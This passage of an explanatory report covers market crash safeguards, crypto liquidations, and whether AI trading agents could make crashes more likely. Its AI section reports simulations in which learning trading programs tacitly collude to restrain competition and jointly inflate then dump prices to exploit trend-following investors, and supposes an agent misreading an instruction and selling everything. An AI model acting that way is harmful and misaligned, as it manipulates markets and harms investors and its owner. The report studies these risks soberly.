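Evidence from China gives more support to the magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the January 2016 halts delayed price adjustment to news and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. But the sample was small, and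 because it involved a rush to buy, it is only indirect evidence about selling.

The evidence best fits a magnet effect that depends on how the halt is designed. The effect appears strongest when the next threshold is close and reaching it would shut investors out for the day. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee cited China when it suggested raising the first US threshold from 7 to 10 percent. The Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020. It drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, which ends trading for the day, because the market has never reached it under the current rules.

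### Cancelling trades afterwards

If every earlier safeguard fails, exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. Cancellation can protect a seller who received a penny for a $40 share, but it takes the shares away from the buyer. Buyers who don't know in advance which trades will stand have a reason to stay out of a falling market.

On 6 May 2010, exchanges decided only after the crash to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. If a share had been trading at $40, they would cancel any trade at $16 or less. A firm that bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $30 would appear to have made $15,000, but the exchange would cancel the purchase and let the sale stand. The firm would then have to buy 1,000 shares to deliver, and at $40 each it would lose $10,000.

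A buyer at $17 would have kept the shares, but nobody could have known that while trading firms were deciding whether to restart their programs. The people who might have stopped the fall by buying at very low prices faced the greatest risk of having their trades cancelled.

The SEC and the exchanges responded by setting in advance how far a price must be from normal before an exchange can cancel a trade. Since 2022, trades inside the price bands have generally stood, so buyers have much less reason to fear cancellation. Firms that make mistakes at plausible prices bear the losses, as Knight did on most of its unwanted trades.

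Linked markets can still have different rules for cancelling trades. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the industry's reporting system after the halts had begun. CME cancelled none of the futures trades made before it halted its own market. A trader who bought an option and hedged it with futures around the start of a halt could have had the option trade cancelled and been left with the futures position.

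## What happens in crypto markets, where automatic sales run without a common halt?

Crypto markets have few of the safeguards that protect share trading. Bitcoin, ether and thousands of other tokens trade day and night on exchanges in many countries. No rule halts trading on all these exchanges at once, and exchanges usually do not cancel completed trades. Many customers trade with borrowed money, and programs sell their holdings automatically if prices fall too far.

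On 12 March 2020, a few bidders won ether for almost nothing in automatic auctions run by MakerDAO, a lending system. On 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed many of their customers' positions, and estimates of the total range from $10 billion to $20 billion.

### How automatic liquidation works

A trader who borrows to buy crypto has to put up collateral, which protects the lender if the price falls. If the collateral drops below a set level, a program automatically closes, or "liquidates", the position. Exchanges usually don't guarantee a warning, according to the BIS's *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*. Some let customers, including small investors, hold positions worth 150 times their collateral.

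Suppose a trader puts up $100 for a $1,000 position and must keep collateral of at least 5 percent of the position's current value. Every dollar the position loses comes out of the collateral. If *d* is the fall in price, written as a fraction, the program sells when:

100 − 1,000*d* = 0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − *d*)

Ignoring fees, this happens after a fall of about 5.3 percent, when the position is worth about $947 and $47 of collateral remains. A 10 percent fall would use up all the collateral, so the program must find a buyer before the price falls by about another 4.7 percentage points.

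Each forced sale can push the price towards the next borrower's limit. In the table, four traders have bought the same number of tokens at $100 each, with different amounts of collateral. Bad news lowers the price to $94, and each forced sale then lowers it by another $2.

| Trader | Collateral per token | Price that triggers a sale | Price reached | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $94.74 | $94 | $92 |
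| B | $12 | $92.63 | $92 | $90 |
| C | $14 | $90.53 | $90 | $88 |
| D | $20 | $84.21 | $88 | No sale |

The news caused a 6 percent fall, and the forced sales doubled it. Portfolio insurance created a similar loop in 1987, but those investors could choose not to sell, while a crypto borrower cannot stop the lender's program from selling.

### MakerDAO's auctions on 12 March 2020

MakerDAO runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. A borrower locks up ether worth more than the loan and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. In 2020, if the ether lost too much value, the system auctioned it. Bidders, known as keepers, first competed to offer the most Dai. Once a bid covered the debt, they competed to accept the least ether, and the borrower got the rest back.

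As the pandemic spread, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value in a day, according to *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020). So many people tried to move money that Ethereum became congested. Users bid for space on the network by offering fees, and Consensys, an Ethereum software company, found that average fees rose to six or seven times what they were in the following days.

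Only four keepers were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). One, run by the foundation behind the system, had technical trouble and could not bid properly for several hours. Another ran out of Dai because it could not resell its newly won ether fast enough. The other two began bidding almost nothing. The system started 4,447 auctions of ether belonging to about 1,200 borrowers. The news site ForkLog, citing a research company, reported that 1,462 auctions ended in bids of zero.

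Dai became scarce because borrowers needed it to repay their loans and keepers needed it to bid, and its price rose to almost $1.13. Anyone who owed 100 Dai then had to spend nearly $113 to repay. *While Stability Lasts* (2020), a mathematical study of such tokens, describes this as a deleveraging spiral, in which each repayment makes the next one more expensive.

Bidders who offered nothing took more than $8 million of ether, leaving about 5.4 million Dai of loans uncovered, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. MakerDAO filled nearly all of the gap by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR, the token whose holders govern the system. This diluted the existing holders' stake. The borrowers lost up to $2.5 million in surplus that they should have got back and received no compensation, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during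 the March market crash* (2020). The uncovered loans and the lost surplus add up to about $8 million, consistent with the value of the ether taken.

MakerDAO's foundation found too little evidence to say whether the zero bids were a coordinated attack. Such bids could have won without coordination, because the designers had relied on competition to raise the bids and had set no realistic minimum price. A program that bid as little as possible would have won once its competitors dropped out.

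MKR holders soon voted to change the auction settings. MakerDAO later replaced the auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. *StableSims* (2022) explains that if the price drops too far, the auction has to restart from an updated market price.

### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

By 2025, the most popular crypto derivatives were perpetual futures, futures contracts with no end date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the token's. The value of outstanding crypto futures reached a record $220 billion on 6 October, according to the investment firm Galaxy. On Friday 10 October, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

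The worst 40 minutes of liquidations, by data company Amberdata's count, began at 20:50 UTC (4:50 p.m. in New York), almost an hour after the main share-trading session there had ended. Bitcoin fell about 15 percent within hours, from $122,000 to $104,000, and some smaller tokens lost up to 80 percent, according to *Binance's Role In The 10 October 2025 Crypto Crash* (2026), an article by the law firm Hauzen. By Monday, bitcoin was back near $115,000, according to Weiss's *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling* (2025). The episode fits the definition of a flash crash only loosely, because bitcoin had regained only about three-fifths of the loss after three days.

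The usual estimate of the total liquidated is $19 billion. Galaxy counted more than $17 billion, with $10.08 billion on the exchange Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what exchanges publish. Hyperliquid records every liquidation on a public blockchain, but outsiders have to rely on other exchanges' own reports. According to ForkLog's *Hyperliquid co-founder says CEX liquidation totals may be underreported*, Hyperliquid's co-founder, Jeff Yan, claimed that some exchanges, including Binance, might report as little as a hundredth of their liquidations in volatile periods. Yan had a motive to make this claim, because Hyperliquid had topped the list of exchanges by reported liquidations. But underreporting would help explain why Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, appeared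 to have liquidated less than a quarter as much as Hyperliquid.

All these totals measure the size of the positions closed. Payment Expert (2026), reporting on the BIS paper, called the $19 billion "direct losses", which is probably a large overstatement. In the $1,000 example, the exchange would record a liquidation of $947, but the trader would have lost $53.

### Automatic deleveraging

Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, and the seller gains what the buyer loses. Suppose a buyer has contracts on ten tokens at $100 each, backed by $100 of collateral. The price drops to $88 before the program can sell them. The buyer has lost $120 but put up only $100, so the exchange owes the seller $20 more than it has collected.

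Exchanges usually cover such gaps from an insurance fund. Hyperliquid first tries to close the position in its order book and then passes it to a pool of money that users have supplied, according to Cointelegraph. If this money runs out, the exchange turns to automatic deleveraging, in which it closes profitable positions to cover losses that others cannot pay. In the example, it would close the seller's position at $90 instead of $88. The seller would gain $100, the amount the buyer had put up.

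Most exchanges choose whose positions to close first by multiplying each account's percentage profit by its leverage, the size of the position relative to the collateral. A seller with a 50 percent profit and tenfold leverage scores 5 and loses the position before a seller with an 80 percent profit and twofold leverage, who scores 1.6. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) showed that this ranking can wipe out the top account's profit and leave a nearly identical account untouched. He argued that taking the same share of everyone's profit would be fairer.

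Having a position closed can hurt a firm more than losing part of its profit. A market maker may have bought a token on one exchange and hedged it by selling futures on another. If the second exchange closes the profitable futures position, the firm is left holding a token that is falling in price, and may have to sell it or stop quoting. BitMEX, the exchange that introduced the ranking formula in 2016, blamed this feedback loop for heavy losses among market makers, according to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*.

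On 10 October, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and its records show automatic deleveraging in more than 19,000 accounts. Chitra estimated that the exchange took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more of traders' profits than it needed. The first version of his paper suggested about $650 million, but it wrongly assumed that traders' collateral, and not only their profits, could be used to cover other people's losses. He revised the paper after the researcher Dan Robinson and other critics objected to his model.

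Yan argued that automatic deleveraging had benefited Hyperliquid's users that day, as Tikta reported in the newsletter *Unchained Daily*. He and Chitra could both be right. The seller whose position closes at $90 makes $20 less than at the market price of $88. But if the price rebounds to $95 a few minutes later, that seller has done better than one who kept the position.

### Did Binance's prices cause the crash?

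Binance accepted USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as collateral. On 10 October, USDe fell to 65 cents there, according to Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025), while it still traded at about a dollar on most other exchanges. Two other tokens used as collateral, each representing a holding of another cryptocurrency, fell 80 to 90 percent below the value of those holdings, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*.

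This mattered because Binance valued such collateral largely by prices in its own order book. Suppose a trader had posted 1,000 USDe and needed at least $800 of collateral. At 65 cents, the USDe would have counted as $650, so the program would have liquidated the trader's positions even if the positions themselves had lost nothing.

Some traders suspected an attack in which someone dumped $90 million of USDe on Binance, knowing that the exchange planned to change its pricing method on 14 October. The head of OKX, a rival exchange, blamed the way Binance had promoted USDe.

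The order of events makes it unlikely that USDe started the crash. The market reached its low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC, and USDe fell severely after 21:36, according to a Binance statement quoted in The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*. Binance later calculated that about 75 percent of the day's liquidations had happened before the three tokens lost their normal values, according to PANews' *Binance released a report on the "1011" market crash* (2026). Binance was defending itself, and outsiders would find the 75 percent figure hard to check, but they can check prices much more easily. A fall that came 15 minutes after the market's low cannot have caused that low, though it could have caused some of the later liquidations.

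Binance admitted two faults. Transfers between customers' accounts slowed for about 33 minutes from 21:18, which kept some people from adding collateral in time. Its price index also gave too much weight to its own order book when trading was thin. Some other tokens briefly traded near zero because the only buy orders left on Binance were forgotten ones, some dating from 2019. These orders had much the same effect as the stub quotes of 2010.

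Most plausibly, the tariff news started the fall, forced sales deepened it, and Binance's faults added to the damage near the end. Nearly four months later, CoinGecko found the exchanges still arguing in public over who was responsible.

### Would a common halt have helped?

A pause on every exchange would have given borrowers time to add collateral and arbitrageurs time to move money to Binance, where USDe was cheapest. MakerDAO had something like an accidental pause in 2020, when congestion delayed the prices its programs used. Its foundation judged that the delay helped borrowers by giving them more time to repay or add collateral.

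Halts are riskier when traders have borrowed heavily. If a trader's collateral covers a 10 percent fall and the price is 15 percent lower after a halt, the exchange has a shortfall that an earlier sale might have avoided. An exchange that halts alone also stops its customers from selling there while prices keep falling elsewhere, and nobody has the authority to halt all exchanges.

Lower leverage would not need that kind of coordination. A trader who put up $500 for the same $1,000 position, under the same 5 percent rule, would not face a forced sale until the price had fallen 47 percent. But exchanges have little reason to limit leverage on their own, because customers who want more can go to a competitor.

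### The defenders' case

Yan pointed out that Hyperliquid stayed online throughout and ended the day with no unpaid debts. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, by insights4vc, reports that no major lender or exchange collapsed. Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, called the episode a stress test that the market, "broadly speaking, passed". She works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, but the main facts support her. No central bank had to lend money, whereas the Federal Reserve had to lend to the Bank of New York in 1985. MakerDAO's token holders had covered its losses in under three weeks.

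Regulated markets can also run short of money to cover defaults. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the London Metal Exchange risked exhausting its default funds when nickel prices soared in March 2022. Chitra notes that traditional clearing houses divide such losses among member firms, generally by hand, and settle disputes in court. Hyperliquid divided its losses in minutes under rules it had published.

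But publishing the rules did not make their effects predictable. Hyperliquid's documents described automatic deleveraging only briefly, according to *Autodeleveraging, Hyperliquid, and the $653m Debate* (thogiti, 2025). Even Chitra, a specialist, at first misjudged what traders could lose. A market maker might know that an exchange could close its hedge but not when, because the hedge's place in the queue depended on everyone else's positions.

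Immediate settlement also left little chance to correct mistakes, so customers relied on the operator's willingness to pay. MakerDAO's borrowers received no compensation. Binance paid $283 million to customers hurt by the fall in USDe and the two other tokens, and offered another $300 million as a goodwill gesture. According to Hauzen, its pledge to compensate customers whose trades had failed excluded losses from "market fluctuations or unrealized profits".

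## Would AI trading agents make crashes more likely?

AI trading agents could make crashes more likely, mainly if many of them share the same weaknesses and together do much of the trading. In simulations, learning programs have held back from competing and pushed prices up before a sudden fall, without being told to cooperate. But no public investigation appears to have traced a market-wide crash to AI agents, and as of late 2026 few financial firms let them trade on their own.

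### How a learned agent differs from a fixed rule

The program that sold 75,000 E-Minis in 2010 followed a simple rule that set its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. An AI trading agent instead uses a learned model to choose its trades. Its owner sets a goal, such as profit, but does not write the strategy.

One way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes a common version called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. After every trade, it updates one entry. In simplified form:

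new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × latest result

The weight *w* sets how much the latest result counts. The full formula also includes the profits the agent expects to make later. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another to see what happens, and it does this less often over time.

Other agents use a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can respond to news stories and written instructions. Owners can give these agents a goal in plain English, but they can't easily predict every trade the agents will make.

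Goldstein points out that testing a learning agent by itself is not enough, because the agent adapts to a market that contains other learning agents. If one firm replaces its program, the other agents may change their behaviour too.

### Agents that share a model

Suppose many agents estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by $10. If some guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel out. If they all use the same model, part of the error is common to all of them and doesn't cancel. For *n* agents, the typical error of their average estimate is:

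$10 × √(*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

Here *c* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Number of agents | Unrelated errors (*c* = 0) | Some shared error (*c* = 0.2) | Much shared error (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $5.29 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $4.56 | $7.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $4.47 | $7.07 |

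When the errors are unrelated, 10,000 agents are far more accurate than ten, but when *c* is 0.5, the extra agents barely help. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that real markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but only if the traders make independent mistakes. Agents that run the same underlying model may make correlated mistakes.

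Nobody appears to have measured *c* for real trading agents. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that a model can steer its users in one direction. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes an agent that Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, built with Anthropic's Claude model. It kept choosing large, well-known companies, and he had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades. Owners who accept a model's default choices may end up in the same shares, but overriding those choices in different ways makes their agents less alike.

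The CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* claims that virtually all the trading systems individuals are building rely on the same few models. Its author, a hydrologist with no trading experience, cites a survey of 906 developers, in which 71 percent of those who regularly used AI coding agents used Claude Code. This is weak evidence because the tool that writes a trading program doesn't necessarily choose its trades, and two people can use the same tool to write programs with opposite strategies.

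An October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA gives better evidence that firms share suppliers. The three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54 percent of the provider relationships that firms reported, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. But the figure covers every use of AI, including customer service and coding.

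### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring your own information and copying others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and chose whether to trade. The models relied more on their own clues and herded less than people had. However, they could be led to herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and copying others was the profitable choice.

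This is encouraging, but it does not rule out the risk from shared models. Each trader in the experiment had its own clue, whereas thousands of agents in a real market may read the same news story and sell at the same moment without copying one another. The experiment also left out borrowed money, loss limits and an order book that can run out of bids, all of which made past crashes worse.

### Learning not to compete

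Traders can also act together because each has learned that holding back is profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the speculators were Q-learning programs that traded with one another repeatedly. These programs had private information about an asset's value. The market also contained a market maker, long-term investors who ignored this information, and "noise traders", who trade for unrelated reasons.

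The next table gives invented profits for one of two such speculators.

| The speculator's own trading | Rival trades cautiously | Rival trades aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $10 | $3 |
| Aggressive | $12 | $6 |

A speculator earns more in a given round by trading aggressively, whatever the rival does. But if both do so, they earn $6 each, because their large trades quickly move the price to the asset's true value. A cartel would agree to trade cautiously, and each speculator would earn $10.

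The programs often reached a similar result without an agreement. Their profits were above the competitive level when noise trading was low or high, but not when it was moderate.

When there was little noise, the programs learned to punish one another for trading aggressively. A sharp price move was a sign that one of them had done so, and the others responded by trading aggressively too. In the example, a speculator who trades aggressively first gains $2 once, then loses $4 in each round of punishment.

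With a lot of noise, the programs became too cautious because they learned badly, which the economists call "artificial stupidity". Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck because it can stop an agent from making the trades that would correct its estimate. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that aggressive trades earn $12 on average and cautious ones $10, and it gives each new result a weight *w* of 0.2. If an aggressive trade then loses $16, which is $28 below average, the new estimate is 0.8 × $12 − 0.2 × $16 = $6.40, so the agent switches to cautious trading and may never discover its mistake. If the trade instead earns $40, which is $28 above average, the estimate rises to $17.60, but the agent keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the error.

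Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the economists themselves say the programs had no agreement or intent. The objection matters for the law because regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against human traders. It makes little difference to other investors, since Goldstein reports that liquidity fell and prices became less informative under both mechanisms.

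Market makers might learn the same restraint. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers settled on wider gaps between their buying and selling prices than they would have under competition. Wider gaps make trading more expensive but do not cause a crash by themselves. However, a large sell order would push prices down further in a less liquid market.

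The collusion experiment cannot show such a fall directly. It extends a standard theoretical model in which traders send market orders and a market maker sets the price, so it has no order book for a large sale to empty. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, described it as a study of how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. In real markets, firms replace their programs and conditions change, perhaps before the learning can stabilise.

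Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets because AI agents, unlike people, don't know whether they are in an experiment. That removes one common problem with laboratory studies, but the simulated market can still differ from the real one in important ways. The argument is also stronger for Q-learning agents than for language models, which might recognise an experiment from its instructions.

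### Exploiting investors who follow trends

A second study by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), bears more directly on crashes. It adds investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited money to correct mispricing. The speculators' programs can also plan, meaning they account for how today's trades will affect later prices.

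The programs learned to create bubbles together and then sell together. The table uses invented prices to show how two speculators could profit from trend followers after good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $102.

| Stage | What happens | Price at the start | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speculators buy until the price reaches the true value | $100 | $102 |
| 2 | They keep buying | $102 | $104 |
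| 3 | Trend followers see the rise and buy | $104 | $107 |
| 4 | The speculators sell everything | $107 | $102 |

If the speculators buy 1,000 shares evenly over the first two stages, they pay about $102 each. They sell for about $104.50 each and make roughly $2,500. The trend followers pay about $105.50 each for shares that are worth $102. In the last stage the price drops by almost 5 percent, although the news about the company was good. Goldstein calls this a "crash-like reversal" in his conference slides. Speculators can also use the same method in reverse, selling together and later buying back at a lower price.

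Like spoofing, the strategy depends on how other traders respond to apparent demand. But these programs actually carry out their trades, whereas Sarao placed orders he meant to cancel. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented the research to a wider audience in October 2026.

The simulation shows that programs can discover this strategy, not that any have used it in a real market. The model assumes only a few informed speculators. If there were many, some would sell early and spoil the scheme. The scheme also depends on trend followers who keep trading after losing money, and on arbitrageurs with too little money to stop it. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot easily look for the pattern in market records.

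### Withdrawing together

Conventional trading programs already tend to withdraw when many prices fall at once. Learned agents could do the same, and severe crashes are harder for them to prepare for because such crashes are too rare to provide much experience.

An agent may also leave because it expects others to leave. If 100 investors each have $100 in a mutual fund and 40 of them withdraw, the fund must raise $4,000. If it can sell its holdings only at a 20 percent discount, it has to sell $5,000 worth. The other 60 investors are left with $5,000, or about $83 each. If only ten had withdrawn, those who stayed would have had about $97 each. An investor who expects many withdrawals therefore has a reason to go first, even if the fund's investments are sound.

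*Ex Machina*, an experimental study, uses a standard economic model of this problem to predict what AI investors should do. In an interview about an experiment of this kind, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) explained that the researchers measure "fragility" by how many investors withdraw too early, while the economy is still strong. The researchers vary how much the investors know about the economy and how risky the payoffs are.

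A run on a fund can start even when every agent values the investments correctly, as long as each expects the others to withdraw. But a model of fund withdrawals is only indirect evidence about flash crashes, because it doesn't explain how bids disappear from an order book in a few seconds.

### Misreading an instruction

An agent might misunderstand its owner. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable" (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

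Existing safeguards would catch some of these mistakes. If a language model confused dollars with index units, as the Citigroup trader did in 2022, a hard limit on the basket's value would block the order, whether a person or a model had entered it.

A misunderstanding is harder to catch when the resulting order is an ordinary size. Suppose an investor with $50,000 in shares tells an agent to "reduce my risk if the market looks dangerous". The investor wants it to sell a fifth of the shares, but it sells them all. If 100,000 such investors gave the same instruction to agents running the same model, the agents might sell $5 billion of shares on the same afternoon instead of the intended $1 billion. Brokers' checks on individual customers would not reveal the problem, because each $50,000 sale would pass almost any limit.

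### Who lets AI agents trade?

Banks and other financial firms use AI agents widely but seldom let them act alone. A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026 had 196 respondents, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those 105 had deployed agents. Most of these agents advised people, who then made and carried out the decisions.

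Only 2 percent of survey respondents reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10 percent expected agents to perform tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. These results describe only the firms that answered, and a hedge fund with a profitable trading agent would have little reason to publicise it. The survey also covered agents, so it does not show how many firms use older kinds of machine learning to predict prices.

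Individuals can be bolder because they don't need anyone's permission. Software such as OpenClaw lets people instruct an agent through a messaging app. Polymarket, where users bet on future events, and the crypto exchanges OKX, Bybit and Kraken have made it easier for agents to place trades. Exchanges have a motive to welcome agents, since bots trade often and exchanges earn money from trades.

The CNA commentary repeats an estimate that AI agents run more than 30 percent of the wallets on Polymarket, and a report that 14 of its 20 most profitable accounts are bots. The second figure doesn't show that AI agents are good traders, because a bot may follow a simple fixed rule, and a list of the most profitable accounts leaves out every bot that lost money.

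Annanay Kapila, a former professional trader who runs a derivatives exchange, doubted that retail agents would succeed on a large scale. He noted that traders do not use language models to predict a share price one second ahead. If he is right, language-model agents are more likely to start or prolong a fall over minutes or hours, while conventional programs still dominate trading on timescales of a second or less.

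### Losses so far

The losses in the Los Angeles Times article were small or simulated. Nesler first gave his agent $100,000 in a simulated account. It avoided chasing a rise in Nvidia's shares but lost on other trades that week. After more adjustments, it gained about 7 percent in 30 days, compared with 4.5 percent for the S&P 500, but its losses along the way reached 22 percent. He also let it bet about $30 of real money on the prediction market Kalshi, and it eventually lost all of it.

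A month is too short to judge a trading strategy, and Nesler himself said that anyone could make similar gains through "dumb luck". But his experience shows that an agent, like a person, can lose its owner's money without any malfunction.

The article reported that the effect of AI agents on markets had "yet to be established". This is difficult partly because trading records do not normally show what kind of model chose an order. Investigators of the 2014 Treasury market episode found no single cause, even though they could study individual algorithms. To trace a crash to a shared language model, investigators would also need to know which model each customer's agent had used and what information it had received.

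The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports could reveal problems at regulated firms before they cause a crash, but they would not cover hobbyists. The CNA commentary suggests that exchanges should pause trading when too many orders come from agents with the same model. An exchange would first need a reliable way to identify the model behind each order, and a trader who wanted to avoid a pause could misreport the model.

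The commentary also claims that a bot trading $10,000 adds as much to this risk as one trading $10 million. This is wrong for any single bot, because the larger one can take a thousand times as many bids. Small bots would matter only if large numbers of them traded in the same direction.

### What central banks say

The Bank of England has become more concerned, though it has not reported that AI agents have damaged a market. Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Systemic risk is a threat to the financial system as a whole.

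In April 2026, the committee still concluded that the financial system had not adopted advanced AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". It added that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly".

A simple feedback calculation shows why more use could raise the danger quickly. Suppose every 1 percent fall makes agents sell enough to cause a further fall of *r* percent, that fall causes more selling, and so on. If *r* is below 1, then:

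total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.3, bad news that initially lowers prices by 2 percent leads to a total fall of 2.9 percent. If agents come to handle twice as much trading and *r* doubles to 0.6, the same news leads to a total fall of 5 percent. The extra fall more than triples, from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. In this example, observers could learn little from a calm market with few agents about how the market would behave with many.

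Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned at the European Central Bank's forum in June that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted to a signal in the same way at once, The Next Web reported. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank had taken a "wait and see" approach to AI. She said the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations. These included work on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

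Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in his speech *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski reported that Hall was concerned about collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

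The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has also warned that widespread use of the same models could make markets move together and worsen stress, according to the CNA commentary. It recommended regular surveys and reports from regulated firms. Barr described the risks of herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning programs in his November speech. He spoke days after the Federal Reserve published a report in which 87 percent of survey respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure also covers worries about cyberattacks, complex borrowing by AI companies and a fall in their shares, so it does not measure concern about trading agents alone.

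These warnings are good reasons to monitor agents, but their number adds little to the evidence. In them, officials describe much the same possibilities that appear in the simulations, and they don't identify any actual crash that AI agents caused.

### Could better-informed agents steady prices?

Agents could also make markets safer. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites evidence that machine learning can make share prices more informative by extracting useful information about companies and their future returns. If a price already reflects what investors can know, they have less reason to revise it suddenly.

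Agents might also bring in buyers sooner during a flash crash. In 2010, many long-term investors who wanted to buy could not act in time. An agent working for a pension fund could search the news, compare prices across markets and place a bid within seconds or minutes. If twenty funds were each willing to buy $100 million of shares whenever prices fell 5 percent without a clear reason, they would supply $2 billion of bids, almost as much as the E-Mini order book contained at 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010.

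This works best if the agents differ. Goldstein is studying markets in which people have information that agents lack, while agents are better at learning from prices. Each group could then correct some of the other's mistakes. If the agents all search only the same websites, they add little new information. The Los Angeles Times raised this concern about prediction markets.

The steadying effect has other limits. An agent with little cash cannot buy much, however well it understands the market. When prices are unreliable, as they were for many funds in August 2015, a cautious agent may stay out for the same reasons a cautious person would. The agent's owner must also have authorised it to buy during a crash, and few of the firms in the British survey expected to let agents execute trades at all.

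## What do these failures imply for AI that runs other infrastructure?

The trading failures are good evidence that automated systems can do harm faster than people can respond, so limits have to be in place beforehand. But they are a poor guide to how much harm AI could do elsewhere, because markets are unusually easy to stop and most of the damage is financial. Grid operators cannot shut off the power for 15 minutes to check their data without causing a blackout, and they cannot undo a blackout the way an exchange can cancel trades.

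Writers on AI risk often cite the crash of 6 May 2010 as a warning about other systems. The North American blackout of August 2003 and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 help to test that comparison.

### How writers on AI risk use the 2010 crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, warned of a "flash war" between autonomous weapons in an article listed by the Washington think tank CNAS (2018). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls the crash one of the best-known examples of instability among autonomous agents.

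| Author | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People give programs instructions based on assumptions that usually hold. Programs keep following the instructions when the assumptions fail. | A far more capable program could do far more harm, without malice or malfunction. |
| Scharre | Programs that interact at machine speed can start a spiral nobody intended. Markets have circuit breakers to stop one, but battlefields do not. | Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. |
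| Hammond and colleagues | Competition favours agents that act faster than their supervisors. Agents that react to one another can form feedback loops, especially if they share a model. | As such agents spread to power grids and other critical systems, sudden instability becomes more likely. |

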